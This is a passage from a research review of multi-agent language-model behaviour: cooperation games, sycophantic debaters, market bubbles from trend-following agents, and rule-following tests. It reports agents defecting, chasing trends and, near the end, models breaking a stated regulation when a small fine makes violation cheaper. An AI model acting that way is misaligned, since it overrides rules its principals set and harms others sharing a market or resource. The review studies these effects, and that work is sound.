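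Without personality scores in the prompt, the cooperation rate was 83% when agents remembered one encounter. Hishiki and colleagues suggest that less agreeable or more anxious agents spread distrust through the mixed groups. The scores may also have made Gemini behave more like an average person, overriding its cooperative default. Giving every agent a score of 0.5 would help separate these explanations. Testing whether more agreeable groups cooperate more would require comparing groups with different average agreeableness.

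Ong, Lye and colleagues (2025) changed both players at once in a small experiment, reported in *Identifying Cooperative Personalities in Multi-agent Contexts through Personality Steering with Representation Engineering*. While a Mistral model played, they shifted its internal activity in a direction associated with agreeableness. Players in their version of the game try to avoid years in prison, and two agreeable players together served 60% fewer years than two unaltered ones. But the change also made agreeable players easier to exploit. Against an opponent that always defected, the median agreeable player cooperated 44% of the time, while the median unaltered player never cooperated.

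### Too little and too much

Too little and too much agreeableness can both do harm, but mostly on different tasks. Low agreeableness hurts when a group can't finish until somebody accepts a proposal, as in bargaining and open-ended research. Coding appears less sensitive to it, at least in some models. On tasks where somebody has to stick to a correct answer or refuse a bad partner, high agreeableness is the problem.

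No experiment has found a single curve across these tasks with the best result at a middle level of agreeableness. Yao and colleagues covered a wide range on one task, and their mixed pair did best at the least sycophantic end. They also told their troublemakers to reason independently, without mentioning selfishness, so these agents differed from the unkind agents of Keluskar and colleagues. A developer may therefore not have to choose a single level of agreeableness. An agent could be warm and willing to compromise on matters of preference, yet change a factual answer only for a good reason. The low r and high v of some debaters suggest that they lack this second habit.

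None of these experiments compared groups running on versions of a model trained to be more or less agreeable. Nearly all set the trait in the prompt, and Ong and colleagues changed the model's activity only while it ran. *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (2026) trained a model to be less sycophantic, but tested it only in conversations between one model and a user. Even in those tests, the trained model gave way at the first objection on one topic where the original had held its position for five turns.

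*Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) comes closest to testing a trained trait in a group. It compared models trained with and without access to other agents' answers. Training with those answers raised individual accuracy at the end of a debate in seven of eight cases, including a rise from 51.5% to 57.8% on mathematics. In the opening round, before the agents had read one another's answers, it helped in only five of the eight and the gains were modest, so testing each agent alone would have missed much of the improvement.

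## Cooperation and selfishness in shared-resource games

In a *social dilemma*, each agent gains by an act that leaves everyone worse off if all do it. The Prisoner's Dilemma is the version for two players. The public goods game works for any number. In each round, every agent has one unit, which it can keep or pay into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot by k and divides it equally among all n agents, including those that paid nothing. If n_c agents contribute, each agent receives

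k × n_c / n, plus 1 if it kept its own unit

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) sets k, the multiplier on pooled contributions, at 2. Each agent gets 2 if everyone contributes and 1 if nobody does. But in a group of n, an agent gets back only 2/n of the unit it contributes, so contributing lowers its own payoff by 1 − 2/n, whatever the others do. The loss is 0.5 in a group of four and 0.97 in a group of 64.

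An agent may still contribute, hoping that others will follow in later rounds. Each additional contributor earns it 2/n, so it breaks even if its example brings in n/2 − 1 others. That means one other agent in a group of four, but 31 in a group of 64. The same willingness to cooperate is therefore much harder to sustain in the larger group.

Willis and colleagues used two other games. In the *collective risk game*, at least half the group must contribute to prevent a disaster. Each agent receives 2 if enough agents contribute, plus 1 if it kept its own unit. The group does best when exactly half contribute, because further contributions add nothing, and worst when it falls one contribution short, because every contribution is then wasted.

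In the *common pool game*, agents harvest something that regrows, such as a forest. An agent that harvests intensively gets twice as much as one that holds back. If all hold back, the stock recovers fully by the next round, and if all harvest intensively, nothing remains to regrow. When only one agent harvests a full forest intensively, the next round's stock falls to 84% in a group of four but only to 99% in a group of 64, so in the larger group one agent's restraint makes little difference.

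### Two earlier experiments

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents privately choose their catches, see what everyone took and discuss it. The remaining fish then double, up to the limit, so the group can take 50 tons a month indefinitely. Across this scenario and two similar ones, GPT-4o did best of the 15 models, with its groups lasting the full 12 months in 53% of runs. Most models' groups never lasted that long. Piatti and colleagues also asked each model to choose a catch with no group present. The share of sustainable choices accounted for 92% of the variation between models in how long their groups lasted, though that figure depends heavily on the few models whose groups survived beyond the first months. The test was better at predicting which models' groups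 would last longer than at predicting whether a group would survive. No model chose sustainably more than 30% of the time when alone, yet some groups lasted because their members agreed on limits in discussion.

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, followed cooperation across ten generations of twelve agents. The agents met in changing pairs, and one agent in each pair could give resources to the other, who received double the amount given. Donors saw how generous their partner had just been to someone else. The six richest agents survived into the next generation, joined by six new agents that wrote their strategies after reading the survivors'. Groups running Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous on average, groups running Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little, and groups running GPT-4o became less generous. Claude's groups succeeded at cooperating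 in only three of five runs. In those three, the first generation gave away 50% to 54% of its resources on average, compared with 44% and 47% in the other two. This difference could reflect a tipping point, but five runs are too few to establish one.

New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, so the rise may have come partly from how Claude rewrites a strategy, not only from the survival of successful agents. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) separated these two causes in a different task. Twenty Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved arithmetic problems. New agents with rewritten copies of successful agents' prompts replaced those that went bankrupt. When wrong answers cost money, accuracy rose from 37% to 94%. When agents paid only for the length of their answers, accuracy fell to 10%. When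 agents were replaced at random, accuracy drifted up to 67%, possibly by chance. Selection can evidently change a group even when no agent knows the incentives.

### Strategies written in advance

In these experiments, every decision took at least one call to a language model, which kept groups small. Willis and colleagues instead had models write complete strategies and turn them into short computer programs, which can play in groups of hundreds without further calls. They used three smaller, cheaper models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini.

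For each game, each model wrote 512 strategies for each of two *attitudes*, "collective" and "selfish". The prompt used one of these words or a synonym, such as "altruistic" or "opportunistic", without defining it. This represents a user who gives an assistant a general direction and then leaves it alone. The prompt also specified that players are anonymous and can't communicate, and that each sees only how many others cooperated in each round.

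GPT's most typical selfish program for the public goods game keeps its unit in the first and last rounds. In between, it contributes only after at least half of the other agents have contributed two rounds in a row. If fewer than half contribute in two consecutive rounds, it never contributes again. If every agent runs this program, none of them ever contributes, because they all keep their units in the first two rounds.

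In the first of three analyses, Willis and colleagues ran each program against every sequence of choices that three opponents could make over seven rounds, and recorded how often it cooperated. This record, which they call a *fingerprint*, is a very thorough measure of how a program's choices depend on those of others in a small group. They then measured the distance between a model's average collective strategy and its average selfish strategy, in units of the typical spread within each set.

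| Game | Model | Collective strategies cooperate | Selfish strategies cooperate | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | Claude | 68% | 8% | 2.0 |
| Public goods | Gemini | 39% | 14% | 0.9 |
| Public goods | GPT | 67% | 9% | 1.8 |
| Collective risk | Claude | 79% | 19% | 1.7 |
| Collective risk | Gemini | 70% | 22% | 1.3 |
| Collective risk | GPT | 91% | 24% | 2.0 |
| Common pool | Claude | 51% | 28% | 0.7 |
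| Common pool | Gemini | 33% | 12% | 0.6 |
| Common pool | GPT | 67% | 15% | 1.4 |

All three models distinguished the attitudes, though the distinction was least clear in the common pool game. In that game, strategies written for the word "collective" itself were closer to the selfish strategies than to those written for "altruistic", "benevolent" and "prosocial". Gemini's collective strategies were the least cooperative in every game. In the public goods game, they most resembled a rule of contributing only if all three opponents had just contributed, while Claude's and GPT's resembled a rule of contributing if at least one had.

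In the public goods game, Gemini's selfish strategies contributed much more often than the other models' did in every round except the last, and they were especially likely to contribute in the first. The selfish strategies' average cooperation rates are similar, at 8%, 14% and 9%, but these averages mostly reflect the later rounds, which have far more possible histories.

### As the selfish share grows

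In the second analysis, self-play, Willis and colleagues drew programs at random from one model's two sets and had them play in groups of 4 to 256, with every mix of attitudes. They rated each group's total payoff, or *welfare*, from 0% (the worst possible) to 100% (the best).

In the public goods game, Gemini's groups did well even when every program was selfish. Welfare in Claude's and GPT's groups collapsed when the share of collective programs fell to about 40%, and GPT's mostly selfish groups ended near the minimum. Gemini therefore had the most successful selfish groups, although its collective strategies were the least cooperative. Willis and colleagues attribute this to the opening move, since a program that waits for others to contribute will do so only if another program contributes first. Gemini's most typical selfish program does not contribute first either, so a group of its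 copies would never contribute. Gemini's selfish groups did well because enough of the other programs in them opened by contributing, which a tester who examined only the typical program would have missed.

In the collective risk game, all three models' groups did best with a roughly even mix of collective and selfish programs. Claude's groups did well with about 40% collective programs, while GPT's needed about 45% and Gemini's about 50%. Groups made up mostly of collective programs contributed more than they needed to. In groups with a selfish majority, welfare fell faster the larger the group was.

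In the common pool game, Gemini's groups of four did well whatever their mix of collective and selfish agents, but even its fully collective groups of 64 reached only 50%. Claude's and GPT's fully collective groups did well at every size, although their mostly selfish groups did worse as group size increased. A developer who tested only groups of four would have picked Gemini for this game.

In a February 2026 version of the paper, Willis and colleagues tested an older set of models, including GPT-5 Mini. In the collective risk game, some of GPT-5 Mini's programs assumed that agents would take turns contributing, for example with even-numbered agents contributing in even rounds. These programs stopped contributing to punish agents that didn't follow the rota, but the other agents had no way of knowing it existed. Groups of 16 or more did disastrously, though anyone who read one of these programs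 beforehand could have seen the problem.

### Copying successful users

The third analysis simulated users who switch to whatever works for others. At the start, hundreds of users were evenly divided among the six combinations of model and attitude. In each generation their agents played four games in random groups. Each user then looked at one other user, chosen at random, and copied that user's model and attitude with probability

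P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(π_other − π_own)))

Here π is a user's payoff, and β sets how strongly users respond to a difference in payoff; it was set to 1. A user copies an equally successful user half the time and a far more successful one almost always. Users also occasionally changed model or attitude at random. The table gives averages over the last 100 of 2,000 generations.

| Game | Group size | Users with a collective attitude | Welfare | Most common choice |
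|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 4 | 40% | 65% | Gemini, selfish (27%) |
| Collective risk | 4 | 18% | 57% | GPT, selfish (38%) |
| Common pool | 4 | 56% | 91% | Gemini, collective (43%) |
| Public goods | 64 | 11% | 4% | GPT, selfish (65%) |
| Collective risk | 64 | 9% | 23% | GPT, selfish (80%) |
| Common pool | 64 | 19% | 15% | Claude, selfish (38%) |

In groups of 64, selfish users took over in all three games and welfare collapsed. The score of 23% in the collective risk game is no better than the others, because under that game's payoffs a group of 64 in which nobody paid would score 24%. The few agents that did pay lowered the score slightly.

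Willis and colleagues think that small groups do better because some of them are entirely collective by chance, and these earn more than the others. If half of all users are collective, this happens in one in 16 groups of four and practically never in groups of 64. Chance can't be the whole explanation, because if some agents always contributed and the rest never did, keeping the unit would earn 0.5 more per round on average in groups of four, however common contributors were. It must also matter that collective programs respond to the others in their group. They keep contributing when they are together and often stop when they are among selfish programs, which leaves selfish agents less to gain.

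Having agents play four times as many games per generation changed little. Making users respond more strongly to payoffs had a larger effect. In the common pool game with groups of four, the share of collective strategies fell from 56% to 12%, yet welfare rose from 91% to 94%. By then, 87% of users had chosen selfish strategies written by Gemini, which preserve the stock well in small groups. The choice of model mattered more here than the attitude the user asked for.

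The simulation assumes that users see one another's payoffs and can switch freely, with no loyalty to hold them back. It is better evidence of a risk in large groups than of how many real users would turn selfish.

### Pairs, groups and populations

GPT-5.4 Mini's selfish strategies won in two of the three games with groups of 64, but the model looks very cooperative in pairs. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) tested it with a method from *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025). Models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a Prisoner's Dilemma of 1,000 rounds, and successful attitudes spread through a population of 12. When the attitudes started out equally common and agents made no errors, cooperation was the most frequent outcome for ten of the 12 combinations of model and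 prompt. GPT-5.4 Mini had the highest rate, with 70% of runs ending in full cooperation.

The aggressive strategies almost never cooperated, and with the default prompt they earned less than half as much as the cooperative ones. In a pair, an agent can refuse to cooperate with an aggressive partner, which then earns little. In a group of 64, an agent that stops contributing hurts the other contributors as much as it hurts the selfish agents. This difference probably explains why refusing to cooperate earns less in pairs but more in large groups, although the two studies also used different prompts and games.

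In *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) had six agents play a collective risk game, with a language model choosing every move. Each agent had 40 units and could pay 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If the group paid less than 120 in total, all its members lost their remaining units with probability p. Reaching the target benefits the group only if p is above one half, yet four of the five models paid about 20 units per agent at every risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when the risk was zero and the payments helped nobody. Agents that divide the target equally can therefore look cooperative without responding to the risk.

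A group that pays only what the target requires can fail when one member is replaced by a different model. Groups running Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite paid almost exactly the required 120 and reached the target in every game. When a Qwen3-235B agent took one of the six places, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round and nobody had paid extra. Groups running Claude Haiku 4.5 paid a little more than necessary, so they could still reach the target despite Qwen's missed payment. Testing one Qwen agent would have revealed the problem. With five scripted partners that each paid their fair share, it paid for nine rounds, skipped the tenth and made the group miss the target in almost every game.

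Huynh and colleagues then simulated imitation between models. When the whole population was one group of six, imitation favoured Qwen, because whoever contributes least earns more than the rest of the group. At a risk of 90%, groups formed this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% when models were picked at random. In a population of 30 that still played in groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. A large population can therefore help cooperation, although Willis and colleagues found that large groups hurt it.

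### How much comes from the model's character

In Willis and colleagues' games, agents could not talk, recognise one another or revise their strategies during play, and each of these restrictions could make cooperation harder. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion from GovSim, agents overused the resource considerably more. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that telling agents how similar they are can induce cooperation, though this was hardest in the public goods game.

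Communication doesn't guarantee success, even with newer models. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in GovSim's lake scenario, with an added minimum catch that each agent needed to avoid starving. With plenty of fish, groups lasted 12 rounds without starvation in 52.5% of runs, and in 75% when they could also pass binding laws. That difference could be due to chance, given the number of comparisons. When the lake could not feed everyone, groups nearly always failed, with or without laws. Equality among agents may matter too. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026), four agents with equal power kept a shared pool near its limit, while unequal power led to earlier and more frequent collapse.

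The more serious limitation for judging character is that the user's prompt specified the attitude, so a model's character could show only in how it interpreted a word like "selfish". Gemini's interpretation was enough to keep its public goods groups productive, so the effect is substantial. But the results don't show how cooperative a model is when nobody specifies an attitude, or whether a developer could change this by training.

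Evidence on that default is mixed. *CoopEval* (2026) reports that modern models nearly always defect in social dilemmas unless the game includes a mechanism that supports cooperation, such as repetition or reputation. *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025) divides models into egoistic and altruistic types, and each model's type stayed the same when the prompt varied. In experiments by Huynh and colleagues, models paid even when it was pointless, but a single change to the prompt could stop some of them. When the researchers told agents, in an otherwise neutrally worded prompt, that only their own cash mattered, Claude's average payment at zero risk fell from 18.0 units to 0.3, and Gemini's from 19.9 to 1.4.

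An agent's default behavior when tested alone may also fail to carry over to a group. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, Malenfant (2026) tested several of that year's stronger models in a game where an agent can give up a reward to uncover a danger that threatens another agent. With a scripted partner that was certain to make good use of the help, Anthropic's Fable 5 helped in 98% of the cases where helping left it worse off, although it understood the payoffs perfectly. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol helped almost only when it stood to gain. In the full game, where the other agent was also a language model, the order reversed. When helping meant giving up a moderate reward, Sol helped 99% of the time and Fable 6%. Fable's teams never succeeded, whatever the size of that reward. Fable may have been unwilling to give up a sure reward when success depended on another agent doing its part,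 but Malenfant did not test this explanation.

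## Risk appetite and price bubbles in simulated markets

If all the agents in a group take the same gamble, they can lose heavily even when none of them is selfish. *Risk appetite* is how readily an agent accepts an uncertain outcome in place of a sure one. It matters wherever agents handle money, and by September 2026 the American broker Robinhood had already reported more than 150,000 trading accounts run by agents, according to Wang and Saxena's *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026).

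Suppose an agent can take a bet that wins 100 or loses 50 at even odds. The average result is a gain of 25. Each possible result lies 75 away from that average, so the standard deviation is 75. An agent that cared only about the average would accept. Economists often describe an agent that dislikes uncertainty with the utility function

u(w) = −exp(−a·w)

w is the agent's wealth and a is its *risk aversion*. The agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility. The utility curve flattens as wealth rises, so a gain adds less utility than an equal loss takes away, and the difference grows with a. This form is called constant absolute risk aversion because the agent treats a given bet the same way regardless of its wealth.

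If a = 0.01 and wealth is counted from its present level, declining the bet gives a utility of −1 and accepting it gives −½(e⁻¹ + e^0.5), or about −1.008, so the agent narrowly declines. It would accept if a were below about 0.0096, and at a = 0.005 it would pay up to 11 for the chance to bet. A tester can therefore estimate a by offering one agent a series of bets and noting where it starts to refuse.

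### The same bet a thousand times

Now suppose a company runs a thousand copies of an agent that accepts the bet. If the bets are independent, the company gains 25,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 2,400 (75 × √1000). A loss would require a result more than ten standard deviations below the average, which practically never happens. If all the copies bet on the same event, together they either win 100,000 or lose 50,000. The average is still 25,000, but the standard deviation is 75,000 and the chance of a loss is one half.

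The single-agent test gives the same result in both cases because each agent faces the same bet, so it can't show whether the company should want bold or cautious agents. A thousand agents with a = 0.01 would all decline. If the bets were independent, the company would miss an almost certain gain of about 25,000, but if they all depended on one event, it would avoid an even chance of losing 50,000. A better test would be to tell the agent how many copies are betting and whether their bets depend on one event. This would show whether the agent takes the others into account, though the tester would still have to find out how closely the bets are linked in practice.

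Most real cases lie between these extremes. Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, use a standard formula for N agents whose results have a standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ:

variance of the average = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

The first term shrinks as the group grows, but the second does not, so it sets a minimum however many agents there are. Even a small correlation matters in a large group. In the example with a thousand bets, a ρ of 0.1 raises the standard deviation of the total from about 2,400 to 23,800.

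### Copies that are wrong together

Traders who bet on the same question can still balance one another if they make different mistakes. Copies of one model tend to make the same ones. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured this in a market where agents bet on which of two answers to a question was true. The agents all ran on Llama 3.1 8B, and their errors had a correlation of 0.70. The formula for the variance can be rearranged to give the number of independent forecasters that N such agents are worth:

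N_eff = N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

At this correlation, either ten or a thousand agents are equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. Markets with between 5 and 40 agents chose the right answer 66% to 70% of the time, while one agent alone was right 70% of the time. Across four model families, agents on different models had a correlation of 0.40, which makes ten agents equivalent to 2.2 independent forecasters.

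Begin and colleagues traced part of the correlation to preference training, which teaches a model to favour answers that were rated above others. In one family of open models, this training raised the correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in a large one. It also raised the large model's accuracy from 68% to 78%, so that model's copies became more alike partly because they were right more often. The questions also came from a test of common misconceptions, which models trained on similar text are especially likely to share. Anthropic's first character training also used ranked answers, so it might have a similar side effect, though Begin and colleagues did not test that.

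Most of this shared error appears even without a market. When Llama agents answered separately, the correlation between their errors was already 0.59. A tester can estimate the shared error by asking one model the same questions several times and checking whether it gets the same ones wrong.

### How forecasts become a bubble

In a market, each agent's trades move the price that other agents respond to. A *bubble* forms when the price rises far above what the asset's income justifies, often because buyers expect it to rise further.

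The first results for language models were fairly reassuring. In *LLM Trading* (2025), Henning, Ojha and colleagues gave 20 copies of one model cash and shares to trade over 30 periods. Each share paid an average dividend of 0.7 per period, cash earned 5% interest, and the experimenters bought back all shares for 14 at the end. The *fundamental value*, the price justified by the share's income, was therefore 14 throughout (0.7 / 0.05). People who play this game typically produce large bubbles. Agents on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o kept the price within about 1 of fundamental value, while those on Grok-2 and GPT-3.5 produced much smaller bubbles than people do. When the researchers mixed six models, one market in three had a bubble.

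These results were not very robust. In *Dissecting AI Trading*, Ouyang and Sui (2026) ran almost the same market for 20 periods and told every agent in the prompt that a share was worth exactly 14. Prices typically missed that value by about 5 with GPT-4o and by more than 10 with Llama 3.1 70B, but hardly at all with its successor, Llama 3.3 70B. During bubbles, agents more often wrote that they planned to sell to a later buyer at a higher price. An agent can therefore answer correctly when asked what a share is worth and still help to inflate the price.

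Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, isolated the part that forecasts play. In each market, six agents forecast the next period's price, and a program set the current price from their forecasts:

price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the average dividend, and the 1.05 reflects the 5% interest on cash. If everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60, which is the fundamental value. If everyone forecasts 100, the price is about 98. High forecasts are therefore nearly correct when everyone shares them, and a forecast of rising prices can be accurate for as long as the others also expect a rise.

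The agents knew the dividend and the interest rate, but not this equation. They earned points only for accuracy, and none if a forecast was off by 7 or more. An agent learned that forecasts were capped at 1,000 only if it tried to go higher. Saxena and colleagues ran each market for 50 periods and counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300 for at least three periods in a row. They tested 15 models and compared them with people from the original experiment, published in 2008. The table shows some results for markets in which all six forecasters were of the same kind.

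| Forecasters | Markets with a bubble | Average peak price |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 100% | 920 |
| o3 | 100% | 810 |
| People | 83% | 790 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40% | 430 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0% | 66 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0% | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | 60 |

Five of the 15 models formed bubbles. Three of the most capable, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, kept the price at or very near 60. Some of this steadiness could come from memory, since GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash could name the original experiment from its instructions. But o3 could name it too, and its markets formed a bubble every time.

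The bubbles came from agents following price trends. Qwen3-14B agents formed a bubble in all 20 markets with step-by-step reasoning on, and in none of 40 with it off. When Saxena and colleagues left reasoning off but told the agents to look for accelerating trends, bubbles formed in 52% of markets. More reasoning made this model worse for the group because the model used it to fit steeper curves to past prices.

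Saxena and colleagues also tried to predict bubbles from single agents. They showed each model the same invented price history, which rose from about 54 to 67 in mostly growing steps, and asked for a forecast two periods ahead. Continuing the last step gives about 75, while an agent that relies on the fundamental value would say 60. Models with high forecasts and middling scores on math and science tests tended to form bubbles. Weaker models with lower forecasts did not form them, and the strongest models mostly kept to 60 in their own markets, even if they had extended the invented trend steeply. This explanation fits the 15 models well, but they have not yet tested it on others.

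### A steady model in unsteady company

GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash looked safe in markets made up only of their own copies, where every agent began near 60 and there was no trend to follow. Saxena and colleagues added one agent running either model to a market of five Qwen3-14B agents. A bubble formed in every run, as it did with all the other agents they tried as the sixth.

A single agent could have done little to prevent this. If it had kept forecasting 60, a rise of 10 in the other five forecasts would still have raised the price by about 8, compared with 9.5 if all six had risen. It would also have earned nothing while the price was far from 60. Both models began by forecasting 60 and switched to following the trend after their forecasts repeatedly missed.

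Gemini 3 Flash worked out how the other agents were probably forecasting and tried to anticipate them. It earned 536 points per period, compared with 320 for GPT-5 Mini in the same position. Bubbles rose and burst faster with Gemini in the market than with six Qwen agents, and rose more slowly with GPT-5 Mini. A developer choosing between the two by earnings would have picked Gemini, which made the market more volatile.

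The outcome was harder to forecast when six different models traded together. Saxena and colleagues ran 50 markets with the same six models, two of which formed bubbles on their own. A bubble appeared in 26 of the markets, sometimes after 25 calm periods. Still, a tester could have shown GPT-5 Mini or Gemini a long history of rising prices and learned that the model would join a bubble others had started.

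### When agreement helps and when it harms

Shared behaviour does not always harm a market. Ross and colleagues simulated a share whose true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. Some traders placed random orders, and the rest were language-model agents that saw a slightly inaccurate estimate of the value. As agents replaced random traders, the price followed the value more closely. This held for Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, the three models tested.

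Bolder trading also kept prices closer to value. For each unit of gap between price and value, Gemini's orders grew by about 1.5 shares and Sonnet's by about 1.15. When agents made up the whole market, the average gap was 1.3 for Gemini and 2.1 for Sonnet. Larger orders corrected the price faster because the agents were nearly always right about the direction.

The agents stopped being right when Ross and colleagues gave them all the same misleading comments. In each round, eight comments claimed that the estimate of the value was 25% to 30% too high. The gap between price and value now grew with the share of agents, and when agents made up the whole market, it was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders. Only 42% of Sonnet's orders pushed the price towards the true value, compared with all of them when the comments were mixed. The comments also told agents to trade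 on the lower estimate, so some of the error may come from following that instruction rather than misjudging the evidence.

A tester could have seen this by showing the misleading comments to one agent. Ross and colleagues also measured how similar models are by giving 64 trading situations to seven models separately. They compared the part of each model's orders that the gap between price and value did not explain. The more capable two models were, the more similar this part was, whether or not they came from the same company.

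This is the basis for the claim in the paper's title, but the evidence needs some caution. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they are not independent. The remainder can also include sensible reactions, such as an agent holding back when it is short of cash, so two models can have similar remainders without sharing an error.

Agents can also share a tendency to be cautious. Wang and Saxena simulated a crash about as deep as the American "Flash Crash" of 2010. When they added 400 agents on a model that sells when prices fall, the drop deepened from 9.2% to 17.3%, with no attacker involved. Selling a falling share can look prudent for one owner, but when hundreds of agents sell at once, they push the price down further.

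Mixing models may protect a market less than the number of models suggests, because only agents that trade affect the price. Li and Bandyopadhyay (2026), in *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow*, ran markets with five agents on each of three small models. They announced the same layoffs in two ways, once with bare facts and once with added explanation. The mix of models stayed the same, but the explanation raised the share of orders from agents on Mistral 7B from 17.5% to 57.4%. The group went from 54 more sell orders than buy orders to 55 more buy orders than sell orders. They measured this by counting who traded, and a tester could roughly predict those counts by showing each model both announcements.

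### Has anyone varied risk appetite alone?

These experiments involve three different things: how agents forecast, whether they make the same mistakes, and how much risk they accept. A standard formula separates them. Suppose an agent has the utility function above and expects a price f next period, plus a dividend of 3. If it thinks that the possible results follow a bell curve with variance s², then at the current price p it wants to hold

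(f + 3 − 1.05p) / (a·s²) shares.

Trend-following raises an agent's forecast, f, when prices have been rising. Shared error makes many agents' forecasts wrong in the same direction. Risk appetite changes only the agent's risk aversion, a, and an agent with half the risk aversion wants twice as many shares on the same forecast.

In *Machine Spirits*, the parameter *a* has no effect on the price. It cancels out when all investors have the same *a* and *s*² and their holdings add up to zero, as they must when one investor's purchase is another's sale. This leaves the equation that Saxena and colleagues used. The agents also owned no shares and could not lose money, so the experiment varied trend-following and left out risk appetite.

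If investors must hold a fixed number of shares between them, higher risk aversion, a, lowers the price, since cautious investors want a discount. But a rise in their forecasts still raises the price by just as much. In this simple theory, a cautious population can therefore still have a bubble, unless its members see more uncertainty as the price climbs and so want to hold fewer shares.

Begin et al. and Ross et al. studied shared error. The differences in order size that Ross et al. measured could equally reflect risk appetite or how much weight each model gave the estimate of the value. Li and Bandyopadhyay gave some agents low-risk aims and others more freedom, but kept these conditions the same when they compared announcements. Henning et al. tested their human traders' risk attitudes between rounds, but not their agents'.

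Ouyang and Sui came closest, using prompts that strengthened or weakened one habit at a time in every agent. The average price appears to have been 17.0 without such a prompt and 22.3 with one that encouraged chasing trends. With a prompt that strengthened loss aversion, the price was 14.1, almost exactly the fundamental value. Weakening loss aversion made no clear difference.

Loss aversion, which means counting a loss more heavily than an equal gain, differs from risk aversion. Offered a sure gain of 100 or an even chance of gaining 50 or 150, a risk-averse agent takes the 100, while an agent that is only loss-averse has no preference because it can't lose. Either trait could lead an agent to decline the bet on winning 100 or losing 50, since a loss-averse agent would decline it if it counted losses more than twice as heavily as gains. The result therefore suggests that a more cautious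 population would have smaller bubbles, but it doesn't establish that a lower risk appetite would shrink them.

Two other experiments set risk appetite in the prompt, but neither shows how it affects a market. In an auction in *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025), agents told to seek risk set higher reserve prices, the lowest prices at which they would sell. Agents told to avoid risk behaved much like those given no instruction, which suggests that the default was already cautious. The auction measured how a single seller decides, not what happens when many agents trade.

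*Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) describes a market with five agents with high risk tolerance and five with medium. Early trials also included agents with low tolerance, but the experimenter removed them because they put nearly all their money elsewhere and rarely traded. If cautious agents stay out of a market, the bolder ones set its price, and the average risk appetite of all the agents may poorly predict how that price behaves.

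## Rule-following in five simulated towns with the same laws

Groups often make rules to limit the damage that selfish or reckless members can do. How well this works depends partly on how members read the rules. A member prone to rule literalism follows the wording even where that defeats the rule's purpose. Suppose a library bans food to protect its books. A literal-minded agent at the door would turn away someone carrying a sealed tin of food but admit someone with an open cup of coffee, because coffee is a drink. Literalism can therefore make an agent either stricter or more lenient than the purpose requires. It also differs from obedience, since an agent that knowingly breaks the ban by bringing in a sandwich is disobedient however it reads the words.

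A test can show whether an agent follows a rule's wording or its purpose only if the two require different acts. If they require the same act, the test measures obedience.

### One agent and one purchasing rule

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models act as a company's purchasing assistant. The prompt included an instruction to keep costs down and a note from the legal department about an environmental regulation on purchases over $1,000. An employee then asked the assistant to choose one of five suppliers of printer toner. The two suppliers with an environmental certificate charged at least $5,200, delivered more slowly and had lower quality ratings. The cheapest uncertified supplier charged $2,800, so obeying the regulation cost at least $2,400 more.

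Different versions of the note worded the regulation as an order ("requires"), stated neutrally that the state had enacted it, or said that it was not mandatory. They also mentioned either no fine or a small, medium or large one. The small fine was $2,400 and the note called an audit unlikely, so breaking the rule cost less on average than obeying it. Each model answered each version 25 times. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier.

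| Model | Order, no fine | Neutral statement, no fine | Order, small fine | Not mandatory, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 71% | 88% | 79% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 100% | 60% | 100% | 68% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 40% | 34% | 18% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 19% | 62% | 27% |

Ten of the twelve models always obeyed when the order didn't mention a fine. With the small fine, five of them still always obeyed, but Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell to 34%, and returned to 100% only when the fine was large and an audit likely. A fine can make breaking a rule seem like something one can pay to do. Okamoto and colleagues compare the result with a well-known study of day-care centres, where parents came late more often after the centres introduced a fine for lateness.

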